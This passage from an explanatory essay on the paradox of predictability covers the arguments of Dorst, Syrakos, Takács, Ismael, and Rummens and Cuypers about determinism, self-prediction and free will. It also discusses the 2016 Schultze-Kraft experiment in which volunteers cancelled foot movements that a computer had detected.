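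Dorst accepts that the situation is logically impossible but wants to know why, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that explains why a theorem is true to one that only shows that it is. Dorst imagines a researcher called Avi who has guessed the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at some past time. Her colleague Trey builds a counterpredictive box, calculates from Avi's guess what the box will do, and feeds it the result. The box does the opposite. If Trey calculated correctly, Avi's guess was wrong, and any revised guess would have been wrong too. It seems strange that a box in the future could guarantee that a guess about the past and the laws is wrong.

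Dorst's solution is the Humean view that laws summarise everything that ever happens and don't make anything happen. Trey's announcement and the box's response are among the events summarised, so the box's response in effect shapes the laws to Avi's disadvantage. Dorst compares this to guessing which melody a pianist is playing by striking a note on the same piano, which changes the melody. Ismael defended a similar solution in 2016 before turning to the one about natural oracles.

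Dorst accepts that this solution works only if there are not yet any facts about the future when Avi guesses, a view of time that is hard to reconcile with relativity. A simpler explanation is that Trey can't calculate correctly. His calculation has to cover everything that affects the box, including the announcement he will make when he finishes, and no announcement is right. Avi's guess could therefore be true, but even from a true guess, Trey can't derive a correct result and feed it to the box.

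### A prediction task that nobody could carry out

Syrakos uses a row of dominoes to show where such a calculation fails. A heavy block sits in one of two slots near the end of the row. In one slot it props up the last domino, and in the other it lets the domino fall. The predictor has to announce what the last domino will do by moving the block. Putting the block in the slot that props the domino up means "it will fall," and putting it in the other slot means "it will stand," so either prediction makes itself false.

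Described without the word "predict", the task is to place the block so that the domino either falls while the block props it up or stays up with nothing propping it. Nobody would be surprised that this is impossible, or think it showed that the laws of physics don't fully determine what a domino does. If the laws were less strict, and a domino could sometimes fall through a block, the predictor might have succeeded.

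Syrakos then puts the predictor in the same room as the dominoes, as a computer that simulates every molecule there, including its own. The simulation works until just before the computer's arm moves the block. The next step depends on where the arm will put the block, which depends on a result that the simulation hasn't reached. If the computer assumes that the domino will fall, the simulated arm props it up and it stands. If the computer assumes that it will stand, it falls. The forecaster's corrections in the election settled on 0.5, but the computer's alternate for ever because they have no fixed point.

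Syrakos also argues that a computer could never fully predict itself, even if nobody was trying to make it fail. Suppose that after one minute of calculating, it had predicted its complete state at two minutes. That state would contain the prediction it had reached by then, which would be its state at four minutes, and that would contain its state at eight, and so on. The computer's memory after one minute would hold its whole future, which is impossible for a finite memory unless the computer is doing nothing. The argument applies only to complete self-prediction, so a computer can still easily predict that it will shut down at midnight.

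### Takács's defence of Popper

Takács thinks Rummens and Cuypers overlooked the case where someone predicts their own decision. Suppose Peter uses a computer to predict his decision from the laws of nature L and the state of his brain S. L and S together imply that he will do P, and P appears on his screen. Reading this changes the state of his brain to S′, and L and S′ may imply that he will do something else, P′. If he then works out P′, reading that changes his brain again. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own decision in advance, and that "scientific determinism", Popper's name for determinism that includes predictability, is therefore false.

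Takács is right that Peter's first calculation leaves something out, but a change in Peter's brain need not change his choice. If he likes coffee and learns that he will order it, he probably still will. His reaction then has a fixed point, and his prediction comes true. His prediction of his choice fails only if he reacts as the box does, or if he tries to predict every detail of his brain along with what he will drink.

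Takács argues that determinism should mean scientific determinism, partly because physicists define quantum mechanics by contrast with full predictability. But refuting scientific determinism does not settle whether the state of the world and the laws of nature fix every choice, and the same is true of Popper's own argument.

### Whether a choice that nobody can correctly announce could be determined

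If nobody can correctly tell a person what they will do, it does not follow that nothing determines what they will do. A short computer program can serve as a counterexample. Syrakos gives one that asks the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false", and then prints the opposite. Nobody can enter a correct prediction, but the program follows its instructions exactly, and anyone who has read them knows what it will print for each input.

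Other people can also predict it. If you type "true" while I watch, I can confidently predict that the program will print "false". My prediction goes wrong when I type it myself, because it becomes the input. Ismael describes this difference as interference, and notes that it makes self-reference awkward for any machine that is part of what it describes. If someone asks a computer whether the next word on its screen will be "no", it can't truthfully answer yes or no, though a second computer could.

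A person could be predictable in the same way. Takács mentions a diner who hears a friend predict that he will order paella, and orders something else to prove the friend wrong. Suppose the friend had first written "anything but paella" on a napkin and folded it before saying "paella" aloud. The written prediction would be correct even though the spoken one failed. The friend can allow for the diner's reaction to the spoken prediction when writing the other, because the diner won't read the napkin until he has ordered.

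This also shows that a predictor can be inside the universe, as the friend at the table is, as long as the diner's choice doesn't depend on the folded prediction. Jupiter's orbit, similarly, doesn't noticeably depend on the astronomer's prediction. The friend's success wouldn't prove that the order was determined.

### What follows for freedom

Some writers nevertheless think the paradox is relevant to freedom. Takács assumes that a free act is one that no predictor could calculate in advance, so refuting scientific determinism is necessary for free will but not sufficient. Rummens and Cuypers reject this assumption. If someone predicts that you will help your neighbour fix a shed, and you see no good reason not to, a correct prediction doesn't make you less free. They also deny that unpredictability is enough for freedom, because even a machine with no mind can do the opposite of what it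 is told it will do.

Rummens and Cuypers think people have "take-it-or-leave-it control", which is more interesting than a fixed tendency to defy predictions. You might ignore a harmless prediction but reject one that came from someone trying to manipulate you. Or you might learn that a social pressure explains one of your preferences and decide you no longer want to act on it. This could all happen in a deterministic world, because hearing the prediction is one of the causes of what you do next. They only conjecture that this control is an essential part of free agency.

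Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, similarly argues that you can make it your policy to defy any prediction you hear, and that this freedom is compatible with determinism. Her later paper adds that a decision works like a self-fulfilling prediction. A computer asked "What answer are you about to display?" can't get it wrong. Likewise, you can't be wrong about what you are deciding to do when you decide it, though you may fail to carry it out. This explains why we don't normally try to forecast our own choices, but it doesn't show whether earlier events determined them.

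Syrakos thinks the paradox has no bearing on freedom, because if a box with two bulbs can defy predictions, our ability to do so can't show that we have a freedom that boxes lack. Syrakos is a libertarian who hopes that people are more than physical systems, and would have liked to reach a different conclusion. The physicist Gea-Banacloche, who reviewed the paper, found it hard to believe that philosophers still take the paradox seriously in debates about free will. Another reviewer, Dzhafarov, disagreed with the paper's main point, and described a demon who tries to predict whether it will move in an hour, knowing that it can do the opposite of whatever it predicts.

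Syrakos is right about libertarian freedom. A compatibilist can still value the ability to respond to predictions, since a person who couldn't change course after learning that someone was manipulating them would lack a kind of control worth having. But compatibilists have other reasons to value this ability, and they don't need the paradox to show that people have it.

### Cancelling a movement that a computer has detected

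People, unlike the box, need time to react and may not want to defy a prediction. The closest thing to a test of the paradox on people is a 2016 experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues. Volunteers played a game against a computer that monitored their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They earned points by pressing a button with one foot whenever they liked while a light was green. The researchers had trained the computer to detect the readiness potential and turn the light red when it did. Anyone who pressed after that lost points.

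The volunteers could cancel a movement if the red light came more than about 0.2 seconds before the movement would have started. If it came later, they started to move anyway, though they could sometimes stop before fully pressing the button. The researchers had to estimate this limit from many trials, because a cancelled movement has no starting time.

As in the thought experiment, a machine detected signs of a coming action, the person received a signal, and the signal changed what the person did. The results are also evidence against one kind of local determination, in which a build-up large enough for the computer to detect is always followed by a movement. If that were so, the red light would have made no difference. The results are not evidence against determinism, because the light was a new cause that reached the brain after the build-up had begun.

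The red light, however, was really an instruction to stop, with a penalty for disobeying, rather than a prediction. It would have had much the same effect if the computer had switched it on at random. The computer also did not predict how people would respond to the light. A forecaster who wrote "will not press" in a sealed note whenever the light turned red early enough would often have been right. In the paradox, by contrast, the predictor fails even though it allows for the effect of its own announcement.

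Researchers also cannot be sure which of the cancelled movements would have happened without the light. If the readiness potential partly reflects random fluctuations, as Schurger and colleagues proposed, some build-ups would have faded without leading to a movement. In those cases the computer would have given a false alarm, and the volunteer would have had no movement to cancel.

The limit of 0.2 seconds suggests that someone could announce a correct prediction even to a person set on defying it, by waiting until it was too late for the person to react. Rummens and Cuypers consider a predictor that beats a counterpredictive device in this way, and reply that waiting so long makes the idea of a prediction "rather meaningless". That seems fair when the prediction is about a foot that has almost started to move.
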